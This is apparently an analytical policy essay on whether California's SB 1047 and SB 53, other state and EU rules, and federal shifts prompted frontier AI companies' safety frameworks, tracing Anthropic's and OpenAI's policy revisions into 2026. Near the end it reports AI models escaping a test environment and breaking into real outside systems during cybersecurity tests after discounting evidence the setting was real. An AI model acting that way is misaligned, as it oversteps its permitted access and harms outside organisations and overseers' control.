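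The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) gave developers duties at each stage. Before training a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it.

Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat its tests, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026 it would also have to hire an outside auditor every year.

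Legislators made some parts of the bill stricter and others weaker. In mid-2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* proposed outside audits from 2028, and the final text moved the start to 2026. But on 15 August Wiener removed the penalty for perjury and a proposed regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The July version had required "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, but the final text required only "reasonable care" to prevent one.

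The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August 2024, the Senate approved the amended version, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. But he also wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", so developers had little reason to think California had given up on regulating AI safety.

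### Letters for and against

In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) told legislators that the protocols in SB 1047 were similar in spirit to frameworks that it, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic had already adopted. It wanted the state to require companies to publish a protocol but not dictate its contents. Under this proposal, a company would share liability for a catastrophe if its poor protocol had contributed to it. Anthropic also said that it did not believe the private sector had adequate incentives to manage these risks. In the worked example's terms, a leading developer was telling legislators that own-motive levels in its industry were too low.

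After the August amendments, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though the company was not certain of this. It pointed out that some companies still had no framework, that others had been vague, and that nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its tests.

On the same day, OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Wiener replied that the company had not criticised any of the bill's provisions, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). ThePrint reports that Google and Meta had also sent him letters of concern, and Meta said the bill would make California unfavourable for AI development.

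In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, former OpenAI employees Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) accused the company of opposing rules it had already accepted. They argued that developers had largely agreed to the bill's requirements at the White House and in Seoul, and that the main difference was that the bill would force companies to show they were keeping these commitments.

That overstates the overlap, since neither set of promises included a yearly audit, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents or a fine. But it is fair to ask why a company would fight a law that mostly requires what it already does. It might dislike the remaining clauses, want a single federal rule, or want to be free to drop its safeguards. OpenAI said it wanted a single federal rule, and its existing safeguards can't show whether it also wanted the freedom to drop them.

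A company's position on the bill was a poor guide to its safety practices. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported SB 1047, according to Digital Trends, but xAI did not publish a safety framework until February 2025. OpenAI opposed the bill eight months after publishing its own framework.

### Safeguards published while SB 1047 was pending

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks in 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047, so the bill cannot have prompted them. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, while the bill was pending. The Seoul commitments came the same month, on the day the Senate passed the bill, and Magic had a policy by late July. Judging by dates alone, SB 1047 could have prompted all three.

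The companies' safety policies don't fit well with the explanation that they were meant to show SB 1047 was unnecessary. A company with that aim had good reason to imitate the bill's more distinctive demands, such as repeatable tests and a protocol that outsiders could check. But critics found Google DeepMind's framework vague, and the Seoul commitments had nothing like the bill's outside audits. The bill's $100 million threshold may have excluded Magic. No company seems to have named SB 1047 as its reason for publishing a policy.

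This evidence is fairly weak, because the bargaining models predict that companies will offer less than a bill would require. A vague framework could have been an attempt to avoid legislation by promising less. But companies could reduce the threat more directly by asking legislators to change the bill, and several did.

### From the veto to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley. In the report, published in June 2025, they recommended transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. They cited the tobacco industry, which had concealed what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a reason to make companies disclose their own findings about risk.

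Wiener had introduced SB 53 that January, according to Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that he amended it in July to include the group's findings.

Legislators then weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. By September, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they had dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They had also raised the annual revenue at which a company faces the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies report on the risks of their internal models confidentially. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing its predecessor, and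 it took effect in January 2026.

SB 53 departs from the experts' report in two important ways. The report stressed independent evaluation, but SB 53 dropped the audit requirement. The report also cautioned against thresholds based on company size, because small developers can build risky models, but SB 53's main duties depend on a developer's revenue.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups raised the second point in a letter to legislators. They also opposed the quarterly reports on internal models, the special whistleblower rules and a $1 million fine for what might be a paperwork error. They wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation. They were much milder about the frameworks themselves, and thanked legislators for changing the level of detail required. These complaints are a rough guide to which clauses went beyond existing practice, though trade groups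 have reason to complain about any duty.

### The bills and company practice side by side

The last column describes practice before Newsom signed SB 53.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53, signed 2025 | Company practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | A written protocol that outsiders can check; no release at unreasonable risk | A published framework on ten subjects, with the standards left to the company | Twelve companies had published frameworks by March 2025 |
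| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Some voluntary sharing of information about risks, with no common deadline |
| Whistleblowers | Protects employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Protects employees who work on serious safety risks | Varied; Anthropic let staff report breaches of its policy anonymously |
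| Audits | Every year from 2026, by an outsider | None | Outside experts tested some models |
| Liability | Courts may consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether a developer took reasonable care | No new liability for harm | General negligence law |
| Penalties | Up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30 per cent, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation | None specific to frameworks |

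The frameworks clause mostly copies what companies were already doing. In *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledges that the major developers had already made frameworks "an industry best practice". SB 1047 came too late to prompt the first two frameworks, and the Seoul deadline better explains most of the rest. So California's legislators can claim little credit for the frameworks' existence.

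California's legislators have a much better claim to credit for the legal duty to follow a safety framework than for the frameworks themselves. SB 53 forbids large developers from violating their own frameworks or making misleading statements about their compliance. Anthropic told Governor Newsom in 2024 that the public could not verify whether companies followed their safety plans.

The whistleblower clause also adds protection, at least for OpenAI's staff. According to Saunders and Kokotajlo, OpenAI had required departing staff to give up the right to criticise it or lose vested shares worth millions of dollars. SB 53 bans contracts that stop employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it covers only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer in another team who comes across a problem has to rely on California's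 general whistleblower law.

SB 53's reporting clause is also new, but much narrower than SB 1047's. SB 1047 would have required a developer to tell the attorney general within 72 hours if someone stole a model's weights, even if nobody was hurt. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report such a theft, because unauthorised access to the weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury.

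The penalties also differ greatly. For a model that cost $100 million in computing, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any company large enough to face it.

### What Anthropic asked for

Comparing a law only with what companies did misses how they influenced it by asking for changes. Several changes that Anthropic requested in July 2024 were not adopted that year but were adopted in SB 53.

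| Anthropic's request in July 2024 | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Let companies decide what their protocols contain | Partly met | Met |
| Remove the Frontier Model Division | Met, though another agency gained some of its powers | Met |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Not met | Met |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not met | Met |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not met | Met |
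| Make a company share liability if its poor protocol contributes to a catastrophe | Largely met | Not met |

The match shows that companies can influence a clause even when it requires something they weren't already doing. It doesn't prove that Anthropic caused the changes, since other companies and trade groups also wanted a lighter law. Legislators can take credit for making incident reports compulsory, but the 15-day deadline may be due more to Anthropic.

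The last row contains the only request in the table that would have put a greater burden on developers. In August 2024 Anthropic warned that transparency rules alone would let companies declare very weak practices and face only "the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It also wanted liability or something similar. SB 53 adds modest fines but no such liability.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, contrasting its disclosure requirements with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. A company that wanted only to avoid regulation would have had no reason to ask for liability. But liability would have burdened Anthropic less than a rival with a weaker protocol, so Anthropic may also have expected to gain an advantage.

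### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, keeps the 72-hour deadline but limits the fine for a first violation to $1 million. In both states, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million, which fits CSIS's finding that the modest bills are the ones that pass.

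Illinois went further than California with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. The audits start in 2028, so a developer that hires auditors in 2027 to prepare for them will be complying early, and legislators will have a strong claim to the credit.

Legislators aren't the only ones with a claim to credit for outside audits. In June 2026, OpenAI published a plan for a federal law that would include yearly outside audits and replace the state laws (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The company may sincerely want audits, and it proposed them before SB 315 became law, but California's legislators had put them into SB 1047 two years before OpenAI's proposal.

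The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act also binds companies that don't sign. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

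Whether a company signed the code had little to do with what it was already doing. Meta refused even though it already had a framework, so it apparently objected more to the code's terms than to having a framework. Mistral had missed the deadline for its public Seoul commitment, but it signed the code, which was backed by law. This is some evidence that a law can get a company to act when a public promise has not.

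### What changes when a law copies existing practice

A law that only requires what some companies already do can still matter, because it binds companies that have not adopted the practice and makes it harder for the others to abandon it.

SB 53 probably binds few companies that had no framework. Its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Several of the companies that missed the Seoul deadline, such as IBM and Samsung, may never have trained a model that large. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing power to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions.

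The law may do more to improve thin frameworks such as xAI's. SB 53 lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including security, outside assessment and the risks of using models internally. But a company only has to describe its approach to each subject, so it can satisfy the law by writing a weak framework and following it.

Anthropic's main argument for codifying existing safeguards, made in its letter supporting SB 53, was that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. If that is right, a law that looks redundant when it passes may be the reason companies still keep many of their safeguards a few years later.

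SB 53 makes it risky for a company to weaken its safeguards secretly but does little to discourage it from doing so openly. A company can be fined for breaking its framework, but it can also rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In the worked example, a company at level 7 with an own-motive level of 4 saves 9 by falling back to 4. A law that fixed the standard at 7 would prevent this if the expected penalty for falling short were more than 9. Under a law like SB 53, the company can fall back to 4 and face only whatever embarrassment its explanation causes.

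It may also encourage companies to promise less. A developer that can be fined for breaking its own rules, but not for having weak ones, has a reason to write rules it can easily keep.

### What companies changed after SB 53

Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is the clearest example of a document written to comply with the new laws. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic published it to meet its statutory obligations, separately from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework cannot be credited to SB 53 alone, because Anthropic says it also uses its public documentation, including this framework, to address requirements in New York and the EU.

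Having two documents could make the law less able to enforce the voluntary one. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with "its own frontier AI framework". If that means the compliance document, Anthropic might break a more ambitious promise in its voluntary policy without violating that clause, though the ban on misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk could still apply. SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping the commitment to pause development from its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months after the law took effect.

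The same revision of the policy added a commitment closer to what SB 53 requires. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Williams and Freund find the information in the two kinds of report broadly consistent, and say no other frontier developer explains its decisions about internal models in such a structured way.

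The result of the clause test is reasonably clear here. The regular assessments came after the law and resemble its requirements, so legislators have a good claim to some of the credit for them. But SB 53 lets companies submit their summaries confidentially. Anthropic deserves the credit for choosing to publish fuller reports and to have outsiders review them in some circumstances.

There is little sign that SB 53 led other companies to publish their first framework. Williams and Freund counted twelve companies with frameworks in early 2026, no more than METR had counted a year earlier. That count would miss changes to existing frameworks, which an investigator could find by comparing versions from before and after September 2025 and looking for new sections on internal use and on responding to critical incidents. If several developers added both within a few months, legislators would be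 the most likely cause, but the EU's code would make it hard to tell whether California's legislators or the EU's were responsible.

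## What companies kept and dropped after the federal threat receded in 2025

While California was writing SB 53, the federal government was moving away from regulating AI, which allows a fourth test. When officials withdraw a threat of regulation, we would expect companies to weaken the safeguards that depended on it and keep the ones they wanted anyway. How much weakening to expect depends on how large the threat was and how much of it went away.

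### How far the federal threat fell

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump signed *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). It revoked dozens of Biden's orders, including the one on AI, so developers of the largest models no longer had to send the government their safety test results. Three days later, Trump signed *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend or rescind whatever stood in the way of American dominance in AI.

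Republicans in Congress then put a ten-year moratorium on state AI rules into their budget bill and tied it to federal broadband funding. The moratorium was the top priority for large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). But 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Senators voted 99-1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

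Microsoft and Meta had both published safety frameworks that February. Their support for the moratorium shows that they would have liked the threat of state regulation removed. It doesn't show that they wanted to drop the frameworks, since the moratorium would also have blocked state rules on matters such as deepfakes and driverless cars.

The administration published its AI Action Plan three weeks after the vote. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), said Biden's order foreshadowed "an onerous regulatory regime" and recommended limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome rules. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations under Biden to ensure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The commission can act against companies that break public promises, so companies now had less to fear from existing law as well as from new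 laws.

Trump tried again to restrain the states on 11 December 2025. His order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might unconstitutionally force developers to disclose information. Those could include transparency laws like SB 53.

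Federal officials also reportedly pressed Republican legislators in Utah to drop an AI safety bill, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. They pressed others in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon theirs, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (March 2026) asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development and not to create a new body to regulate AI. This period ended in June 2026, when Trump ordered a voluntary system for vetting new models and then imposed export controls on Anthropic's latest models, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

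The federal threat receded less than these events suggest, because it was small to begin with. On the ratings given earlier, the chance of a binding federal safety rule fell from 15 per cent in July 2023 to 5 per cent in mid-2025. With that drop, the most that the company in the worked example will accept falls from 6.3 to 5.3. The threat explanation therefore predicts that voluntary safeguards would weaken somewhat but not collapse.

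It is also uncertain when the federal threat receded. The Republican platform promised in July 2024 to repeal Biden's order, so companies could have begun adjusting when Trump won that November, or earlier.

### Retreats in the spring of 2025

In early March 2025 Anthropic removed its 2023 commitments to the White House from its website. The Midas Project noticed, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company still intended to honour the commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

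An earlier version of Anthropic's page on its commitments linked its risk assessments to the White House promises. The version updated in July 2026 instead links them to the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and two other agreements. But the practices continue, including red-teaming, a bug bounty and outside testing. Removing Biden's name from a web page takes almost no effort and would please the new administration, so it is weak evidence that Anthropic's safety work depended on the previous one.

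Late reports are somewhat better evidence, because they affect what the public can learn about a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published its safety report about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. GPT-4.1 was more capable than any model on sale in July 2023, when the White House commitments were made, so this explanation holds only if the frontier in those commitments advances as better models are released. xAI missed its own May deadline for a final safety framework and published one in August.

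OpenAI also rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The new version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. It removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks and left it to other company policies.

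The receding federal threat doesn't fully explain the timing, because Anthropic had loosened some commitments before 2025. In October 2024, it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund describe this as broadening the "extreme emergency" clause of 2023. In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive tests from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval left too little time to improve the tests.

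That was three weeks before the presidential election and only 16 days after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so Anthropic had probably drafted most of the changes while the bill could still have become law. Developers were already loosening their policies before the federal reversal. OpenAI may have taken its clause on rivals from Anthropic, as it had earlier taken the idea of a framework.

### What companies kept or strengthened

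In May 2025 Anthropic first applied its level 3 safeguards. They include classifiers, separate models that screen users' requests and the main model's answers for help with chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had not established that its model was dangerous enough to require the safeguards, but could no longer rule it out. Some other companies added similar classifiers.

The threat of federal regulation was near its lowest point at the time, so this is good evidence that Anthropic had its own reasons. But Anthropic was also keeping a promise from 2023, and breaking it would have been embarrassing whatever had led the company to make it.

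Anthropic also made the safeguards easier to achieve shortly before applying them. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company narrowed its level 3 security standard on 14 May 2025. The standard no longer required it to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that large numbers of people were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a public model than by stealing one, but the timing was convenient for the company.

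Developers also kept letting governments test their models after Trump revoked Biden's order. Anthropic still works with testing institutes in Britain and the United States. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Microsoft, Google and xAI would hand over new models before release, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*.

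Officials still cared about testing, which weakens this as evidence for the firm explanation. The Action Plan supported federal testing, and the government was a customer. In an October 2025 statement, Amodei cited a $200 million defence agreement and Anthropic's offer of Claude across the federal government for a dollar. A company that wants such contracts has reason to cooperate with federal testers even if it fears no law. By May 2026 officials were worried about Anthropic's new Mythos model, so the latest agreements may have been an early response to the returning threat of regulation.

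Anthropic's handling of that model is better evidence. In April 2026 it withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to selected partners for defensive work, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. No law required this, and Anthropic gave up whatever the public would have paid. A purely selfish company might have done the same to avoid being blamed for a major cyberattack, but that motive also supports the firm explanation.

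Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on military use of its models, and Anthropic challenged the label in court. No other AI company had faced an equivalent sanction, according to *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, from the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Fear of regulation can't explain why a company would keep a safeguard that officials were penalising. But these limits restrict what customers do with a model, and a company might defend them while cutting back on safety testing.

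### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic made the most important retreat of the period on 24 February 2026, when it published version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table compares version 3 with the version it replaced.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose risks Anthropic can't adequately reduce | Anthropic would not train or release them, subject to the clause on rivals | Anthropic will delay highly capable models only if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors all have strong safety measures |
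| Protecting model weights from hostile states | Required at a later safety level | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Level 3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Written case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | A recommendation for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Reports on overall risk | No regular schedule | Every three to six months |
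| Plans for future safeguards | Fixed requirements, mostly undefined beyond level 3 | A published list of goals that Anthropic will grade itself on but is not bound to meet |

Anthropic did not lower any safeguard then in use. It weakened its promises about models that did not yet exist.

### A lost threat or a lost hope

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't enough to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

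The earlier policy made this ambiguity worse. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because declaring it would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause.

The second reason was an "anti-regulatory political climate". The third was that a company acting alone could hardly meet the requirements for very advanced models. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protecting model weights from the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably take help from national security agencies.

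Anthropic's second reason, the political climate, is consistent with the threat explanation, since the company relaxed its policy after the government stopped threatening to regulate. But in 2023 it had described governments as future partners who would require the same safeguards of everyone. It may have relaxed the policy because it lost hope of such rules, not because it stopped fearing them.

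A company could retreat in the same way whether it had stopped fearing regulation or stopped expecting government help. The company described earlier cared about the whole industry's safety and never feared a law. It moved to level 7 only because governments might help make its standard common, so it returns to level 4 if they stop listening.

The two accounts imply different responses to the new climate. A company that had feared regulation would welcome it, whereas one that had hoped for common rules would keep asking for them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. The following month David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, criticised its calls for more regulation, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). Amodei replied by stressing how much he and the administration agreed on, but one goal in the company's 2026 plan is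 still to publish proposals for laws that become stricter as risks rise.

This favours the lost-hope explanation, though not overwhelmingly. Williams and Freund point out that if Anthropic believes only common rules can solve the problem, it should be campaigning harder for them.

The particular promises Anthropic dropped are weaker evidence of its motives than they might seem. A company that had lost hope of common rules would drop the promises that achieve little unless rivals make them too, while one that no longer feared regulation would drop the most burdensome ones. A promise to pause fits both descriptions, because a company that pauses loses its position, and the pause does little for public safety if rivals carry on.

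Version 3 offers to delay development if competitors adopt strong safety measures, as a company that had lost hope might. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether they have, so it may never have to delay.

Anthropic's account is biased on this question. No company would say it was relaxing its safeguards because it no longer feared a law, and disappointment with governments is a more respectable reason to give.

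The choice between the two matters less for dividing credit than it first appears. If the promise to pause depended on the hope of common rules, the officials who seemed likely to make those rules helped sustain the promise, and those who ended that hope share responsibility for the promise being dropped. By contrast, the RAND finding would probably have forced Anthropic to revise its policy under any government that did not actively help with security.

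### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Critics and defenders of the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy agreed on more than their tone suggested. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz collects both sides in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* and concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. He also thinks admitting this early was better than quietly breaking them later.

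Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had earlier rebuked a critic who doubted that the conditions for a pause were clear. Habryka complains that Anthropic gained from these assurances because they made it more acceptable to work at a company racing to build advanced AI. Yet he considers the old policy unworkable and supports abandoning it.

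Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had been too optimistic about the prospects for policy and coordination. He defended the new version as an attempt to find which commitments have the most influence under these worse conditions. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept most of the reasoning. They still worried that other developers would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

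They were also less troubled than other critics because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. If they were right, the public lost little when Anthropic withdrew the promise, but the promise got too much credit in 2023. If Anthropic would in fact have paused, the public lost a good deal. Nobody can settle this from the record, because Anthropic never declared that the conditions for a pause had been met.

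A promise can change what a company does even if the company would eventually have broken it. Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to build the level 3 classifiers in time, because releasing its next models without them would have broken its promise. The new goals put less pressure on staff, because the company can miss one and still release a model.

### Other changes in the same months

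Competition intensified throughout the period. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI raised $110 billion in early 2026 at a valuation of $730 billion, and Anthropic raised $30 billion at $380 billion. The center's newsletter describes version 3 as part of a trend in which developers weaken their commitments as the profits at stake grow. Competition would lead a company to cut whatever delays a release, which is consistent with the late reports, the longer gaps between tests and the dropped promise to pause.

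The federal threat explains the pattern less well. Biden's order had mainly required developers to share information about their safety tests, and companies kept giving federal testers access to their models. They mostly weakened safeguards that the federal government had never required.

Better models gave Anthropic a reason to add classifiers in 2025 and to restrict Mythos Preview in 2026. But they also brought the company closer to the capability levels at which its old promises would become very expensive to keep. Its promise to pause required almost no sacrifice while dangerous models were years away, so Anthropic might have dropped it in 2026 under any president.

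State and European rules were meanwhile becoming stricter, so the total regulatory threat to developers may not have fallen. If regulation was keeping safeguards in place, those covered by the new rules should have lasted better than the rest.

| Date | Change | Direction | Covered by SB 53 or the EU code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic broadens its clause on rivals | Weaker | No |
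| March–April 2025 | Google publishes a safety report late; OpenAI omits one | Weaker | Not yet; SB 53 has required reports on new frontier models since January 2026 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI adds a clause on rivals | Weaker | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's framework stops tracking persuasion | Weaker | Not yet; the EU code named harmful manipulation as a risk in July 2025 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard | Weaker | Not yet |
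| May 2025 | Anthropic applies its level 3 safeguards | Stronger | Not yet |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind adds harmful manipulation to its framework | Stronger | Yes |
| December 2025 | Anthropic publishes its compliance framework | Stronger | Yes |
| February 2026 | Anthropic drops its promise to pause | Weaker | Partly; the EU code bars going ahead at unacceptable risk, but companies set their own criteria |
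| February 2026 | Anthropic begins regular risk reports | Stronger | Largely |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Stronger | No |
| May 2026 | Microsoft, Google and xAI agree to federal testing | Stronger | No |

Five of the six retreats either happened before the new rules covered the safeguard or concerned something the rules never covered. The exception is the promise to pause, which the EU code covers only loosely. This fits the view that state and European legislators were supporting safeguards while the federal government withdrew. But the table lists notable public changes, not a random sample. Anthropic appears most often partly because it publishes a log of every revision. A company that changed its practices quietly would appear to have changed less than it did.

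Legislators also left the most expensive promises out of SB 53 or let companies define them. Companies had the most reason to drop these promises anyway.

Comparing Anthropic's two policies avoids part of this problem, because the same company wrote both within three months. Its compliance framework covers cyberattacks, nuclear and radiological weapons, and harmful manipulation, but version 3 of its voluntary policy has no threshold for any of them. Anthropic may have moved its coverage of these risks to the document where the law required it. Williams and Freund also suggest that the company may no longer think cyberattacks or nuclear and radiological risks are likely to lead to a catastrophe on the scale the voluntary policy addresses. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview shows that it was willing to act on cyber risk without a written threshold.

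That explanation fits manipulation less well. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework three months before the EU code appeared, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after. Anthropic covers manipulation only in the document it wrote for regulators. European officials have a better claim to credit for this safeguard than any of the three companies.

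## What companies did when the federal threat returned in 2026

The 2025 test also works in reverse. If the threat of regulation was supporting some safeguards, we would expect companies to strengthen them when it returns. On the ratings given earlier, the chance of a binding federal safety rule rose from 5 per cent in mid-2025 to 40 per cent in September 2026. In the worked example, the most the company will accept therefore rises from 5.3 to 7.8.

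Companies promised and adopted new safeguards in the second half of 2026. But in the same months their models broke into other organisations' computers, which would have given the companies reason to be more careful whatever the government did.

### How the threat came back

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for how developers deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The law firm called the order "light-touch". King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) judged it the second Trump administration's most comprehensive action on AI governance so far, although the White House denied that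 it was overseeing models.

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order. Their praise is weak evidence of their motives, because the order required nothing of them.

Mondaq (2026) attributes the administration's change of course to the arrival of more capable frontier models. Anthropic responded to those capabilities before the government did, restricting Mythos Preview in April. On the day Trump signed the order, Anthropic said it had given another 150 organisations access to Mythos. It was loosening the restriction slightly as officials became more involved, which is the opposite of what the threat explanation predicts.

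The framework is little help in assigning credit because the government kept it confidential, so outsiders can't compare what the government asked for with what developers were already doing. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

Congress posed a more conventional threat. Over the summer, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act for comment, according to the law firm Haug Partners. The draft proposed transparency requirements and third-party audits, and would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to the lobbying firm ML Strategies.

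That draft offered developers some relief because it would have suspended state laws. Suppose a federal law would cost a company 10 but would suspend state laws that cost it 7. The net cost would be 3, and a company that expected the states to go further might prefer the federal law to no federal law. A rise in the draft's chance of passing therefore threatened developers less than it would have without the clause on state laws.

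In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

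In early September an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity. Within days Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all said that AI development needed to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026). Their proposals relied on companies acting together and, to some extent, on government regulation.

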